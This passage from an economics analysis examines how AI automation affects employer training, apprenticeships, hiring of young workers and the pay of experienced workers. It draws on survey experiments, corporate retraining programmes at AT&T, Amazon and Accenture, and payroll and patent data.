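Because the government fixes many of the fees that tax advisers charge, a firm that works faster earns more mainly by serving more clients. Brüll and colleagues conclude that employers expect to keep most of this gain instead of sharing it with staff. But their questions on profit and pay are hard to compare. The profit question concerned the effect of AI and set no time limit, while the pay question covered the next 12 months and rises for any reason. If employers keep most of the gain, they have a motive to pay for training, because in Acemoglu and Pischke's theory firms train when pay rises by less than output.

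Employers who saw the institute's figures were more likely to say that automation had created new areas of work. The share rose by 4.8 percentage points for prompt engineering (writing instructions for AI systems) and by 3.9 points for legal tech (using and supporting software for legal work). It rose by 2.8 points for checking automated results, which 89 per cent already considered important, and by 1.4 points for data protection and compliance.

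These answers are weaker evidence about jobs than they seem. In the English version of the questionnaire, the question is which areas of work "have emerged". A chart that respondents saw a few minutes earlier cannot have created work at their firms, so it must have changed how they thought about the question or what they felt they ought to answer. Even if the tasks are real, they would make jobs broader without necessarily requiring deeper expertise. Checking a tax return prepared by AI takes knowledge of tax law, but a clerk might learn to write useful prompts in a day.

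### What the training plans amount to

About 46 per cent of employers who planned to invest or train, or roughly 35 per cent of all respondents, intended to provide specialised courses. The questionnaire's example was a certificate in "fibutronics", a German qualification in digital bookkeeping. Seeing the institute's figures raised the share planning such courses by 1.7 percentage points and had no clear effect on plans for general education, such as part-time study. The survey had no question about what the courses would teach, so the list of new tasks is the best guide to the skills employers had in mind: working with AI and legal software, checking the results and monitoring compliance.

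The figure of 76 per cent probably overstates the share of firms that planned to train anyone. The question was whether the firm was planning "investments or further training" on automation, and one of the follow-up options was hardware and software, so an employer who planned only to buy a ChatGPT subscription could truthfully say yes. All respondents had also just watched a video in which the president of the tax advisers' chamber said that ChatGPT could pass the tax clerks' exam. This may have made them more willing to report a plan, but it does not bias the comparison between the two groups, because both saw the video.

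Even a sincere plan to train staff is weaker evidence than spending on training. A firm can answer yes without committing to anything, but one that pays for a course gives up money and several days of a clerk's work, so it must believe the skill is worth more than that. Firms also did not have to give a sum, date or number of people, so an hour's webinar for one clerk counts as much as a year-long certificate for ten. Fewer than half of the firms in Brunello and colleagues' data spent anything on training.

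Some evidence suggests that the employers meant what they said. Among those who had not heard of AI tools designed for tax work, seeing the institute's figures raised the share who clicked on a link to learn more by 2.4 percentage points, from 81 per cent. Brüll and colleagues also cite research by Menkhoff finding that German firms that planned to adopt AI generally did so. But buying software is quicker and easier than training people, and neither finding shows that any clerk took a course.

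### AT&T's Workforce 2020

Large companies have published what they spent on retraining, and some of their programmes are old enough to have results. *Why Upskilling Our Employees is Essential For Our Business*, by two AT&T executives (Arnoldi and Lake, 2017), describes the American telephone company's move into mobile services and data in the 2010s. According to Tec de Monterrey, a Mexican university, AT&T had found that half of its 250,000 employees lacked the skills it needed to stay competitive. It responded with Workforce 2020, a programme that would cost more than $1 billion. Fortune reported that the company aimed to retrain 100,000 of its nearly 270,000 employees for "radically new jobs" by 2020.

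AT&T told WorkingNation, an American news site about employment, that in one year it had spent $250 million on training and another $34 million on tuition fees, and that staff had trained for about 20 million hours. By then, employees had completed 2.6 million online courses.

The total later reached 5.2 million courses, according to *A Fixed Gaze Toward the Future*, a trade magazine article in Chief Learning Officer. That is about 20 for each employee, so most must have been short. More than 3,000 people had earned nanodegrees, online technical qualifications that usually take months, and more than 700 had enrolled in advanced degrees in subjects such as data science and cybersecurity. These programmes are much better evidence of deeper specialisation, but the people in them amount to less than 4 per cent of the 100,000 AT&T had set out to retrain.

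Total training hours can also be a misleading measure of retraining. AT&T reported giving 210,000 employees 15 million hours of training in 2021, at a cost of $158 million. Only about 670,000 of those hours went to what the company called skills transformation. The average employee trained for about 71 hours that year, of which about three were preparation for a different kind of work.

AT&T did give one figure on job moves. Employees who had completed retraining and applied for another job in the company were 50 per cent more likely to get one than other internal applicants. For example, if 10 per cent of the others succeeded, 15 per cent of the retrained applicants did. But employees chose whether to train, and those who spend their evenings on a course may be more ambitious or able than their colleagues and might have won more of the jobs anyway.

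AT&T employed about 140,990 people at the end of 2024, according to AI CERTs, a certification company that cites AT&T's annual filing. This is little more than half the number it had when the programme began. The earlier figure included the satellite television business DirecTV, which AT&T moved into a separate company in 2021, and other employees retired or resigned, so the fall of 129,000 overstates how many people lost their jobs. Still, a retraining programme of this size did not keep the workforce at its old level, and the course totals do not show whether people who trained were more likely to stay.

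### Amazon's Upskilling 2025

In 2019, Amazon promised to spend $700 million on training 100,000 of its American employees by 2025 for jobs in high demand, at Amazon or elsewhere. More than 15,000 enrolled in the first year. By 2021, 70,000 had taken part, and Amazon raised the pledge that year to $1.2 billion for 300,000 people, just over 30 per cent of its American workforce.

Some of the courses led to specific jobs. ITPro's *Amazon to pay college tuition fees for 750,000 front-line employees* describes a programme of up to six months that trained data-centre technicians on the job, and a one-year apprenticeship in design and research. A third programme let junior IT staff study at their own pace for technical roles that could pay an extra $10,000 a year. Amazon (2021) lists other programmes, including an apprenticeship in robotics and courses in machine learning. All of these could deepen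 a worker's expertise.

Amazon later announced that it had trained more than 700,000 employees, seven times its target. That total was worldwide, but the original target of 100,000 covered only the United States. Amazon counted 425,000 participants there, about 1.4 times the 300,000 it had promised in 2021.

Amazon's pledged spending per trainee also fell as the programme grew, from $7,000 in the first pledge to $4,000 in the second. The company has reported spending more than $1.2 billion on more than 350,000 American employees, or about $3,400 each. Such an average can include both year-long apprenticeships that cost tens of thousands of dollars and short online courses that cost almost nothing.

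The largest programme, Amazon's Career Choice, prepays tuition for front-line staff, even if they then leave the company. In June 2026 Amazon committed another $1 billion to Career Choice by 2030, as part of a new $2.5 billion pledge. By Becker's reasoning, a firm should not pay for skills that its staff will take elsewhere. But free tuition can attract applicants to whom Amazon would otherwise have to offer higher pay, in which case employees bear part of the cost through lower wages. The programme also costs Amazon little for employees who never use it.

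The number of people Amazon has trained is a poor measure of the programme's success, because some of the training is for jobs elsewhere. The total includes warehouse workers who train as lorry drivers and leave for better-paid jobs, but also those who finish the same course, find no driving job and stay in the warehouse without having benefited. It is therefore weak evidence of how well the programme protects people from automation, which matters because Amazon is trying to replace many of its warehouse jobs with robots. Measuring that protection would require data on what each participant was doing and earning a few years later.

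### Accenture's training and dismissals

Accenture, a consulting company, trained staff for AI while dismissing others. In the financial year that ended in August 2025, it spent $1 billion on about 47 million hours of training, with an emphasis on generative AI. That is about 60 hours and $1,300 per employee. By then it also had about 77,000 AI and data specialists, close to its goal of 80,000 by August 2026. This total does not separate existing staff who had retrained from people Accenture had hired as specialists.

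In September 2025 Accenture announced a restructuring that would cost $865 million, including severance pay and the sale of two businesses. It would put the savings into training and efficiency, according to The Star's *Accenture beats revenue estimates, plans $865 million restructuring amid AI shift* (2025). The chief executive, Julie Sweet, said that retraining was the main strategy, but that Accenture was also "exiting people so we can get more of the skills in we need" (Lichtenberg, 2025, *Accenture’s $865 million reinvention includes saying goodbye to people without the right AI skills*). These were people the company saw no workable way to retrain in the time available. By April 2026 the cost had reached $923 million, and Accenture had made promotion depend on skill with AI, according to Fortune (2026).

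A firm may retrain some people and replace others because some would take too long to retrain. Suppose a consultant brings in $10,000 a month, but only $5,000 a month while retraining. If the course costs $5,000 and replacing the consultant would cost $40,000 in severance and recruitment, retraining is cheaper only if it takes less than seven months. The firm would therefore dismiss a consultant who needed a year to learn the new work, even one who would do it well afterwards. This calculation leaves out what the consultant loses by being out of work, because the firm does not pay for it. When Accenture judged that someone could not be retrained, it may have meant only that retraining would take too long to be worth the company's money.

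News reports on the dismissals relied on changes in the total number of staff.

| Date | Accenture employees |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | 801,000 |
| May 2025 | 791,000 |
| August 2025 | 779,000 |
| April 2026 | 786,000 |
| August 2026 | 814,000 |

Channel Insider's *Accenture's Harsh AI Reality Check* described the fall in headcount after May 2025 as more than 11,000 job cuts, and InsiderPH's *Accenture job cuts hit 22,000 in 2025* (2025) reported 22,000 by counting from February. Both figures are net falls in headcount, not counts of dismissals. If 30,000 people leave in three months and 18,000 join, headcount falls by 12,000, however many of the 30,000 were dismissed. Accenture could therefore have dismissed many more or many fewer people than the reported figures.

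Accenture's headcount grew again in 2026, as Sweet had said it would. The company had about 814,000 employees at the end of August 2026, 35,000 more than a year earlier and more than before the cuts. This growth did little for the people it had dismissed, because the new jobs went to people with the skills it wanted. A firm can also use AI heavily and still add staff, as long as clients keep buying more.

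That may not last. In October 2026 Sweet said that AI had raised revenue per employee and that Accenture would keep hiring in 2027, including beginners, but more slowly (Fairfield, 2026, *Accenture CEO*). The gain in revenue per employee looks small so far, since revenue grew by 5 per cent in the year to August 2026, after adjusting for exchange rates, while the number of employees grew by about 4.5 per cent.

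### What a fair comparison would need

The tax-adviser experiment had a proper comparison group but mainly measured training plans. The companies reported courses that had actually taken place, but they had no comparison group, so their reports cannot show what would have happened to the same people without the courses.

Comparing employees who took a retraining course with those who did not can overstate its effect, because the volunteers may have been the people the company most wanted to keep. Suppose a company is automating the work of 1,000 employees and offers them a course, which half of them take. Three years later, 400 of the 500 who took it still work there, compared with 300 of the 500 who did not. The trained employees were a third more likely to keep their jobs, but if 375 of them would have stayed anyway, the course helped only 25 more people stay.

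Even those 25 may not represent jobs saved. If the company had always planned to keep 700 positions, the 25 took places that would otherwise have gone to colleagues who did not train, and the course changed who lost their jobs but not how many people did. AT&T's figure on internal applicants has the same problem, because an employee who fills a vacancy keeps another applicant from getting it.

A fair comparison group would be people in the same jobs who wanted the training just as much but did not get it at the time. When a course has more applicants than places, the company can create such a group by drawing lots. ITPro reported that applications to Amazon's programmes surged during the pandemic, so a lottery may well have been practical. Researchers would then compare the two groups' employment and pay over time using tax or social security records, which also cover people who leave the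 company.

By choosing participants by lottery from the applicants, the company could measure whether the course helped those who took it, but not whether it harmed their colleagues. To detect that harm, the company could introduce the programme at randomly chosen sites first and compare all workers there, trained or not, with all workers at the sites still waiting. If the training only changed who kept a job, employment would fall by the same amount at both sets of sites. A company that has already chosen its sites could use difference-in-differences instead, as Hellsten and colleagues did with Danish firms.

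The comparison would also have to run for several years. At the German firms that Battisti and colleagues studied, the results for routine workers looked better after three years than after six, so a company that counts promotions soon after a course ends could report a success that later fades. The sites still waiting for the programme would have to go without it for that long, which a company in a hurry to retrain its staff may not accept.

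## Swiss firms' training places for beginners

A company that retrains its existing staff may still take on fewer beginners without dismissing anyone, by offering fewer apprenticeships or leaving junior posts empty. Gschwendt and Schilter (2026), in *Automation in the Wake of GenAI*, studied this decision in an experiment with recruiters at more than 2,800 Swiss firms, covering over 100 occupations. When the recruiters expected automation, they planned to offer fewer training places.

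### The scenarios

In the preregistered design, *The Effect of Automation on Firm-Based Training* (Gschwendt, Schilter and Wolter, 2024), each recruiter read the result of an imaginary analysis by their own firm. It predicted that machines would take over 20, 40 or 60 per cent of a trained specialist's tasks after two, four or six years, with no change before then. A computer randomly chose three of the nine possible combinations for each firm, which reported how each would change the number of apprentices it started training that year. Because the choice was random, differences between the answers should reflect the scenarios and not the kind of firm that saw them.

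Firms planned larger cuts when they expected machines to take over more tasks or to do so sooner. The planned cuts were markedly larger in occupations with a lot of routine work, in occupations exposed to AI, and at large firms.

The effect of timing makes sense because a Swiss apprenticeship usually lasts three or four years. If automation is two years away, it will arrive during the training and take over some of the work the apprentice was going to do. If it is six years away, the firm can expect the apprentice to finish training and do two or three years of skilled work before it arrives.

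The effect of firm size is harder to explain. The researchers predicted that firms that profit from apprentices during the training would cut more places than firms that lose money at first and hope to hire the graduates. They thought small firms were more likely to be in the second group, so larger cuts at large firms fit the prediction. In the German figures from 1991, however, large firms were the ones that lost money on apprentices. Part of the difference may be arithmetic, since a firm with 50 apprentices can cut a fifth of its places, while a firm with one apprentice has to keep the place or abolish it.

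Recruiters who see three versions of the same question can also guess what the researchers are varying, and may feel they should give a bigger answer for 60 per cent automation than for 20 per cent. The direction of the results is therefore more reliable than their size.

Cutting training places also need not reduce the number of apprentices or harm beginners, if nobody wanted those places. Swiss companies offered around 87,000 places in one recent year and could not fill them all, according to Swissinfo's *Thousands of apprenticeship positions remain unfilled in Switzerland*. After ChatGPT's release, young people also searched less for apprenticeships that involve mainly mental work and a lot of language, according to earlier research by Goller, Gschwendt and Wolter cited in the registered design.

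### Fewer specialists or fewer beginners

A firm may cut training because it will need fewer people in the occupation, or even though it will still need trained specialists. Gschwendt and Schilter call the second case an erosion of the training pipeline.

Suppose a firm has 20 training places and expects automation to reduce its need for specialists by a fifth. If it cut training by the same proportion, it would offer 16 places. If it offers only 15, lower demand explains four of the five lost places and erosion explains one.

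In the Swiss experiment, erosion accounted for less than a third of the average planned cut in training places. Most of the planned cuts therefore reflect a belief that the occupation will shrink, and these may spare young people from training for jobs that will not exist. Erosion is more worrying because the firm will later need specialists it did not train, and firms cannot all hire them from each other. Its share was substantially larger in routine and AI-exposed occupations, and when machines would take over a high proportion of tasks.

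### How beginners pay for their training

A firm might stop training people it will need because the income from beginners' work normally pays for their general training, and AI can now do much of that work. According to *The AI Becker problem*, an essay by the economist Luis Garicano on Silicon Continent, a law firm can bill $400 to $600 an hour for a first-year associate who reviews contracts. That income covers the associate's salary and helps pay for their training.

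*Relational knowledge transfers* (Garicano and Rayo, 2017) models this bargain. The apprentice has no money, and nobody can enforce a promise to pay for the training later. The apprentice can leave at any time and earn a living from what they have learned, so an expert who taught everything at the start would never be paid. The expert therefore teaches gradually, and the apprentice stays because there is more to learn.

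For example, suppose a fully trained lawyer produces $200,000 a year after living costs, the firm and the apprentice both discount future income at 10 per cent a year, and the firm keeps everything the apprentice produces during training. An apprentice with a year to go can know enough to produce at most about $181,000 a year alone, because earning that from today is worth the same as earning $200,000 a year from next year. An apprentice with more than a year to go must know less, or leaving would pay better than staying.

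The firm then has to choose how long the training lasts. If F is a trained lawyer's yearly output, r the discount rate and T the length of training in years, the apprentice starts with an output of F × e^(−rT). The value of the whole apprenticeship to the firm is

T × F × e^(−rT)

because output grows at the discount rate, which makes each year worth as much as the first. A five-year apprenticeship is worth about $607,000 to the firm, a ten-year one $736,000 and a 15-year one $669,000. A longer apprenticeship brings more years of work but has to start from a lower level of knowledge. The best length is 1/r, or ten years here, and the apprentice starts at 1/e of full output, where e is about 2.718. The firm teaches that first part for nothing, and the apprentice works for the rest.

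Garicano and Rayo add AI to the model in *Training in the Age of AI*. AI raises the floor, because an apprentice who knows less than the AI is no longer useful. The firm has to teach that much for free, which leaves it less knowledge to exchange for the apprentice's work. AI may also raise the ceiling by making fully trained people more productive. The table applies both changes to the example.

| Thousands of dollars, except ratio and length | Before AI | AI does the simple work | AI also helps experts |
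|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly output of AI alone | – | 150 | 150 |
| Yearly output of a trained lawyer | 200 | 200 | 450 |
| Ratio of lawyer to AI | – | 1.3 | 3.0 |
| Apprentice's yearly output at the start | 74 | 150 | 166 |
| Length of training | 10 years | 2.9 years | 10 years |
| Value to the firm | 736 | 432 | 1,655 |

If recruiting an apprentice and getting them started costs $500,000, the firm trains apprentices before AI arrives but stops when AI takes over the simple work. It still wants trained lawyers, but it cannot recover the cost of training them. If AI also makes experts much more productive, training becomes more profitable than it was before AI.

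Garicano and Rayo's main result is that training is at least as profitable as before whenever the ratio exceeds e. Below e, training may be less profitable, and the apprenticeship collapses when the floor gets close to the ceiling. In the example, if AI raised a trained lawyer's output to $350,000, the ratio would be only 2.3, but the apprenticeship would be worth about $1.27 million.

A shorter apprenticeship benefits anyone who still gets one, since the lawyer in the middle column keeps their full income after three years instead of ten. People the firm never takes on lose out.

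The model fits the Swiss finding that erosion matters more when machines take over a large share of the tasks. But the experiment does not test the model directly, because the scenarios in the registered design did not specify whether the automated tasks were the simple ones or whether specialists would become more productive. To apply the model, a firm would have to know what its experts produce with AI and what the AI produces alone, and few firms could measure either.

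If beginners cannot pay for their training, someone could lend them the money or pay for them. Kellogg Insight's *Are Apprentices an Endangered Species?* (2026) mentions government grants and loans, and contracts under which trainees accept lower pay for a long time afterwards. Singapore refunds up to 90 per cent of wage costs to firms that provide certified training, according to Silicon Continent. Rayo prefers that universities teach more, so that graduates start work above the level of the AI. This would move the cost of training from employers to students and taxpayers, and it would work only if a classroom can teach what associates used to learn from real cases.

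### Human skill as a reserve

A firm also has a reason to keep training people if it needs them when AI fails. In the model by Singh and colleagues, a worker shares a task with an AI system that is more accurate but sometimes breaks down. The firm decides how much of the work to give the worker. Giving the worker more lowers output now, but it keeps the worker's skill from fading and may improve it.

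Suppose the AI gets 900 of every 1,000 tasks right when it works, and a junior employee working alone would get 500 right. If the employee is involved in every task, 20 fewer per 1,000 are done correctly, because the employee sometimes overrules a right answer. After a year of this, the employee can do 126 more tasks per 1,000 correctly than after a year of watching.

| Correct tasks per 1,000 | AI fails 30% of the time | AI fails 10% of the time |
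|---|---|---|
| Lost this year | 14 | 18 |
| Gained next year if the employee stays | 38 | 13 |
| Expected gain if half of such employees leave | 19 | 6 |

The employee's extra skill is useful only when the AI is down. If the AI fails 30 per cent of the time, the practice is worth its cost, unless a more skilled employee's higher pay uses up the gain. If it fails 10 per cent of the time, the firm lets the skill fade. More reliable AI therefore weakens the incentive to train, but more capable AI that fails just as often does not, as long as workers cannot move to another employer.

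Mobility weakens the incentive because the skill is general. In the table, if half the employees leave and the firm replaces them with people who lack the practice, the expected gain falls from 38 tasks to 19. That leaves only five tasks to cover the higher pay. Singh and colleagues prove that mobility reduces a firm's investment in skill when workers give little attention to how much a job will teach them. They also describe a case where one firm builds skill while an identical rival hires the workers the first firm has trained.

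When workers can change employers, competition for staff can also shift practice from beginners to people who are already almost as good as the AI. If workers cannot leave, the firm gives the most practice to the least skilled, because they have the most to learn and cost the least to employ.

The model assumes that employing a junior worker is always profitable, so it covers how much practice beginners get, not whether firms hire them. A firm could keep the same number of juniors while they learned less each year. Some employers try to prevent this. Singh and colleagues report that Shell requires early-career employees to frame a problem themselves before they use AI.

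Singh and colleagues cite two studies that provide evidence for the loss of skill that the model assumes. In one, after experienced endoscopists had got used to working with AI, the share of patients in whom they found a precancerous growth without it fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent. In the other, programmers who relied on AI to learn a new software library ended up worse at reading and correcting code on their own. The programmers are more like beginners than the endoscopists are, because they had not learned the skill before relying on AI.

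### Young workers since 2022

American payroll data on actual employment point in the same direction as the Swiss firms' plans. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) used records from ADP, the largest payroll provider in the United States. They found that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13 per cent in relative terms since generative AI became widespread.

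Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) extended the records to June 2026. By then, employment of young workers in exposed occupations was 19 per cent lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young workers in less exposed occupations. The gap had widened steadily since August 2025. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap, and there was no sign of economy-wide job losses.

The 19 per cent gap may partly reflect young people taking jobs in less exposed occupations instead of exposed ones, so it does not measure how many lost their jobs. Suppose each group of occupations would have employed 100 young people, but ten of those who would have entered exposed occupations enter less exposed ones instead. Employment is then 90 in the exposed group and 110 in the other, a gap of 18 per cent, although everybody has a job. Such shifts would help explain why total employment held up. But a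 young person who wanted to be a programmer and now works in a shop has still lost a chance to learn programming.

Hosseini and Lichtinger (2025), in *Generative AI as Seniority-Biased Technological Change*, studied individual firms instead of occupations, using the résumés of 65 million workers at more than 280,000 American firms from 2015 to 2025. They counted a firm as an adopter of generative AI if it advertised for people to build the technology into its work. Garicano (2025), in *Discussion of AI in the Knowledge Economy*, summarises their finding that junior employment at adopting firms fell mainly because these firms hired more slowly, while they promoted more of their existing staff.

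Promotions complicate this comparison because they reduce the number of juniors without anyone losing a job. But slower hiring was the main cause of the fall, and it affects people who never appear in the firm's records.

These results do not yet show that erosion of the training pipeline is a bigger problem in the United States than in the Swiss plans. If employment of experienced workers has held up, firms may still need specialists but have stopped bringing in beginners, or they may simply need fewer programmers. Suppose a firm employs 100 programmers, 20 of them under 26, and decides that it needs only 90. If it hires fewer graduates and dismisses nobody, the number of young programmers falls by half while the number of older ones stays the same. For the first few years, the fall in demand affects only beginners. The payroll data cannot yet distinguish such a fall in demand from erosion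 of the pipeline, but the Swiss experiment was designed to do so.

The fall may also be temporary. *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge* (2025) cites a model by Friebel and colleagues in which an AI shock changes the number of juniors a firm wants for each senior. The firm then freezes hiring, and its junior numbers fluctuate before they settle.

### Other causes

According to Fortune, critics disputed the payroll results as soon as the first version appeared. Sceptics of the AI explanation have pointed to economic uncertainty, companies shrinking again after the pandemic, and work moving abroad.

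The timing supports their argument. The US Federal Reserve began raising interest rates from near zero in March 2022, eight months before ChatGPT's release, and rates passed 5 per cent in 2023. Technology companies had hired heavily in 2021, when borrowing was cheap, and many of their jobs are highly exposed to AI. Language models could also do far less of a beginner's work in 2023 than in 2026, so the earliest part of the decline is the hardest to attribute to AI.

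Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the original 13 per cent decline after controlling for shocks to each firm. If high interest rates make a company cut hiring by a tenth across all jobs, its exposed and less exposed jobs shrink together, so comparing them shows no gap. This control removes much of the effect of interest rates. It does not remove the effect of over-hiring if a company took on too many young programmers in 2021 but the right number of young salespeople. It also does not remove the effect of moving work abroad, because jobs that people do entirely on a computer are easy to move and are also the most exposed to AI.

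Later data weaken some of these explanations. The Federal Reserve started cutting rates in September 2024, and a correction to the hiring of 2021 should have been over by 2026, but the gap kept growing. Garicano (2025), in *AI and the Future of Talent*, notes that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found the losses where AI automates tasks, not where it helps people do them. High interest rates would not obviously produce that pattern. AI is therefore likely part of the cause, and probably a larger part in 2026 than in 2023, but the data do not show how much of the gap it explains.

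Simpler figures on graduates are much less informative. Silicon Continent reports that unemployment among new American graduates had risen by 30 per cent since the pandemic, compared with 18 per cent for all workers. It also cites data from LinkedIn profiles showing that hiring of new graduates had fallen by 25 per cent. Garicano himself calls this the weakest kind of correlation and gives over-hiring in 2021 as another possible cause.

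### Employers that kept hiring beginners

AI can also give firms a reason to hire more beginners, because beginners often gain the most from it. Garicano cites a study of 5,179 customer support agents in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novices by 34 per cent, while experienced agents gained little. He argues that AI makes novices more valuable when firms use it to advise them, but replaces them when firms use it to do the work alone.

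German firms that adopted AI seem to have trained more apprentices. In a panel of German establishments from 2019 to 2023, sustained use of AI was associated with 14 per cent more new apprenticeships at firms that already trained apprentices, but it did not lead other firms to start. These firms also gave existing staff slightly more training and directed more of it to the highly skilled. Growing firms may both buy AI and take on more apprentices, so AI may not have caused the increase. Most of the period was also before language models were widely used. Still, the German data cover actual apprenticeships, whereas the Swiss recruiters were responding to hypothetical automation.

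In the United States, Bank of America planned to hold its junior hiring steady at nearly 4,000 people in 2026, according to McKinsey Quarterly's *Building expertise in the age of AI*.

Surveys of employers give a more optimistic picture than the payroll data. Emerging Europe's *The first rung is vanishing* reports research by Strada, an American education foundation, in which senior recruitment managers were 2.7 times as likely to expect AI to increase entry-level hiring in 2026 as to expect a decrease. This ratio leaves out everyone who expected no change, so it would be the same whether 54 per cent expected an increase and 20 per cent a decrease, or 5.4 per cent and 2 per cent. It is also based on the number of managers, not jobs, so a small firm that plans to hire one more graduate can offset a large one that plans to hire 500 fewer.

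## What happened to skilled workers' jobs and pay

In the American payroll data up to June 2026, experienced workers in exposed occupations had not lost jobs the way beginners had. But workers can keep their jobs and still lose pay, and total employment in an occupation can stay the same while different people fill the jobs. Studies that follow the same people for several years can detect both, although most cover technology from before ChatGPT.

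### Stock analysts, 2010 to 2016

Stock analysts at banks and brokers forecast companies' profits and advise clients which shares to buy. In the 2010s, investors could increasingly get similar forecasts from AI tools that processed company filings, news and social media. In *Artificial Intelligence and High-Skilled Work*, Grennan and Michaely (2021) studied how analysts responded between 2010 and 2016.

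Grennan and Michaely measured each stock's exposure to AI by the number of social media posts about it, because more posts gave AI tools more data to analyse. The average analyst covered 8.5 stocks, two of which were in the most exposed quarter. Popular companies may differ from others in other ways, so the researchers also used the length of headlines in *USA Today*. Editors cut headlines to fit the space that advertisements leave, and companies that happened to get short headlines attracted more posts. This method deals with differences between companies, but it does not separate the effect of AI from that of public attention. Investors can read the posts themselves, and analysts have less to discover about a widely discussed company. Michaely had a stake in TipRanks, the firm that supplied the data on posts, and sat on its board.

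Exposed analysts moved to other stocks. When a stock entered the most exposed quarter, analysts were about 7 per cent less likely to start covering it and 10 per cent more likely to stop. They also relied more on social skills, attending about 25 per cent more meetings with company managers and investors. On conference calls, they asked less about sales and profits and more about things that are hard to measure, such as brand strength, though this change is only marginally significant. The work seems to have become somewhat deeper, but the study did not count tasks, so it does not show whether the job became narrower.

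More analysts also left the profession. For an analyst with 2.4 more exposed stocks than average, the chance of leaving in a given quarter rose from 3.9 to about 4.5 per cent, or from about 15 to 17 in 100 each year. Departures among the most accurate forecasters rose by about 60 per cent. Analysts voted the best in an annual poll of investors were no more likely to leave, perhaps because the poll reflects popularity more than accuracy. Investors in the same poll ranked profit forecasts among the least important things an analyst provides.

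Grennan and Michaely infer that analysts' pay fell, but they had no data on actual pay. Their evidence is that the prices of more exposed stocks moved about a quarter of a percentage point less after a change of recommendation, and analysts earn more when their research generates trading. However, a bank might pay extra for an analyst who can arrange a meeting with a chief executive.

The number of analysts per stock fell, so these results do not show an offset for the occupation, although the estimate of that fall is also only marginally significant. In later slides, Grennan and Michaely report that analysts were slightly less likely to leave if their firm had bought AI or data companies. They also traced more than 900 analysts who left between 2004 and 2016. About 35 per cent went into asset management or research for investors, 16 per cent into corporate finance and 9 per cent into investor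 relations. Some probably earned more than before, but the study did not record their new pay.

This evidence is now dated. One analyst told Grennan and Michaely that "autopilot never replaced pilots, it just changed their job". In their slides, they listed explaining findings to clients as something AI could not do, but language models can now do much of it. There is little evidence on how analysts have fared since then. The nearest substitute is the Danish data on chatbots discussed below, which cover accountants and financial advisers but not stock analysts.

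### When a helpful technology lowers pay

*Technology and Labor Displacement* (Kogan, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2023) covers far more occupations and uses data on actual earnings. It links breakthrough patents to US social security records from 1978 to 2016, which track a person's pay even after they change employer or occupation.

Kogan and colleagues used GPT-4 to sort the tasks in official job descriptions into routine and non-routine ones, then compared the text of each patent with both groups. If a patent resembled an occupation's routine tasks, they classed it as labour-saving, meaning that it replaces workers. If it resembled the non-routine tasks, they classed it as labour-augmenting, meaning that it helps people do their work. For example, an automatic payment system for car parks saves the labour of parking attendants, while a system for estimating construction costs augments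 architects. An invention can also do both, as with a method for copying DNA that augments biochemists but saves the labour of laboratory technicians.

The table shows the effect of moving from median exposure to the 90th percentile. An occupation here means one occupation within one industry.

| Outcome | Labour-saving | Labour-augmenting |
|---|---|---|
| **Occupation, over ten years** | | |
| Total pay | −4.6% | +9.1% |
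| Employment | −2.7 to −3.9% | Rose |
| Average pay | −0.7 to −1.7% | No clear change |
| **Individuals, over five years** | | |
| Pay of existing workers | −2.2 to −2.9% | −1.0 to −1.7% |
| Pay of newcomers, relative to similar existing workers' earlier pay | No clear change | +2.4 to +4.1% |

Total pay in an occupation fell where patents were labelled as replacing workers and rose where they were labelled as helping them, which supports the labels. Existing workers lost pay in both cases. Occupational averages hide much of this loss. For labour-saving technology, they imply a fall of only about 0.4 per cent over five years, compared with at least 2.2 per cent for individual workers. The averages may fall less because the lowest-paid people leave first, as may have happened among accounting clerks.

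Experienced workers can lose even from a technology that helps with their work. Kogan and colleagues attribute this to skill obsolescence, as with the German machinists. For example, an architect may earn more than colleagues because of a talent for estimating costs with the old methods. A new estimating system makes architects more productive as a group but removes that advantage, and a newcomer trained on the system may use it better.

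They add this idea to a model of pay. In simplified form, the change in an existing worker's pay is

g − β − ω × (s − s̄)

where g is the rise in what employers pay for the task, and β is the skill that every existing worker loses when the technology changes. The worker's old skill is s, and s̄ is the average in the occupation, both in logarithms. The last term arises because some workers have to start again at a skill level drawn at random from the occupation, and ω is the chance of that happening. Starting again is bad news for the best workers and good news for the worst.

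Suppose g is 1 per cent, β is 2 per cent and ω is 10 per cent. An average worker loses 1 per cent. A worker whose skill is 0.5 above average loses 6 per cent, and one whose skill is 0.5 below average gains 4 per cent.

Actual losses from labour-augmenting technology followed a similar pattern. Workers in the lower half of their occupation's pay scale lost nothing on average, while those in the top 5 per cent lost 4.6 per cent. Workers under 35 were unaffected, while the oldest group, aged 45 to 55, did 1.4 to 1.7 percentage points worse. Older German workers also lost the most when apprenticeship curricula changed. Losses from labour-saving technology, by contrast, were similar at every age and pay level.

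These averages understate what happened to some people. The chance of losing a job and suffering a large fall in earnings over five years was about 17 per cent, and high exposure to labour-saving technology raised it by 1.1 percentage points. Workers who suffered such a loss typically lost about 60 per cent of their earnings, so one extra case per 100 workers accounts for roughly half of the average loss. For the best-paid 5 per cent, labour-augmenting technology raised the same risk by 3.8 percentage points.

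Patents show what firms in an industry invented, which may differ from what they used. Firms might also invent technology in response to changes in the labour market, so Kogan and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the patents they could predict from earlier breakthroughs in other fields. The estimates were similar, but the average loss from labour-augmenting technology was no longer clearly different from zero. The gap between older and younger workers remained, so the evidence that this technology hurts some experienced workers is stronger than the evidence that it hurts the average worker. The results for newcomers come from a much smaller sample, and people who move into a changing occupation may be unusually able.

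### A rising average and poorer workers

An occupation can pass the offset test even if everyone originally in it fails. Suppose 100 workers each earn $50,000, and their employers adopt a technology that makes the work more productive. Twenty workers lose their jobs and find worse ones. The other 80 stay at slightly lower pay, and employers hire 50 newcomers who know the technology.

| | Before | After |
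|---|---|---|
| Original workers still in the occupation | 100 at $50,000 | 80 at $49,000 |
| Newcomers | – | 50 at $56,000 |
| Original workers now elsewhere | – | 20 at $35,000 |
| Employment in the occupation | 100 | 130 |
| Total pay in the occupation | $5.00 million | $6.72 million |
| Average pay in the occupation | $50,000 | $51,700 |
| Average pay of the original 100 | $50,000 | $46,200 |

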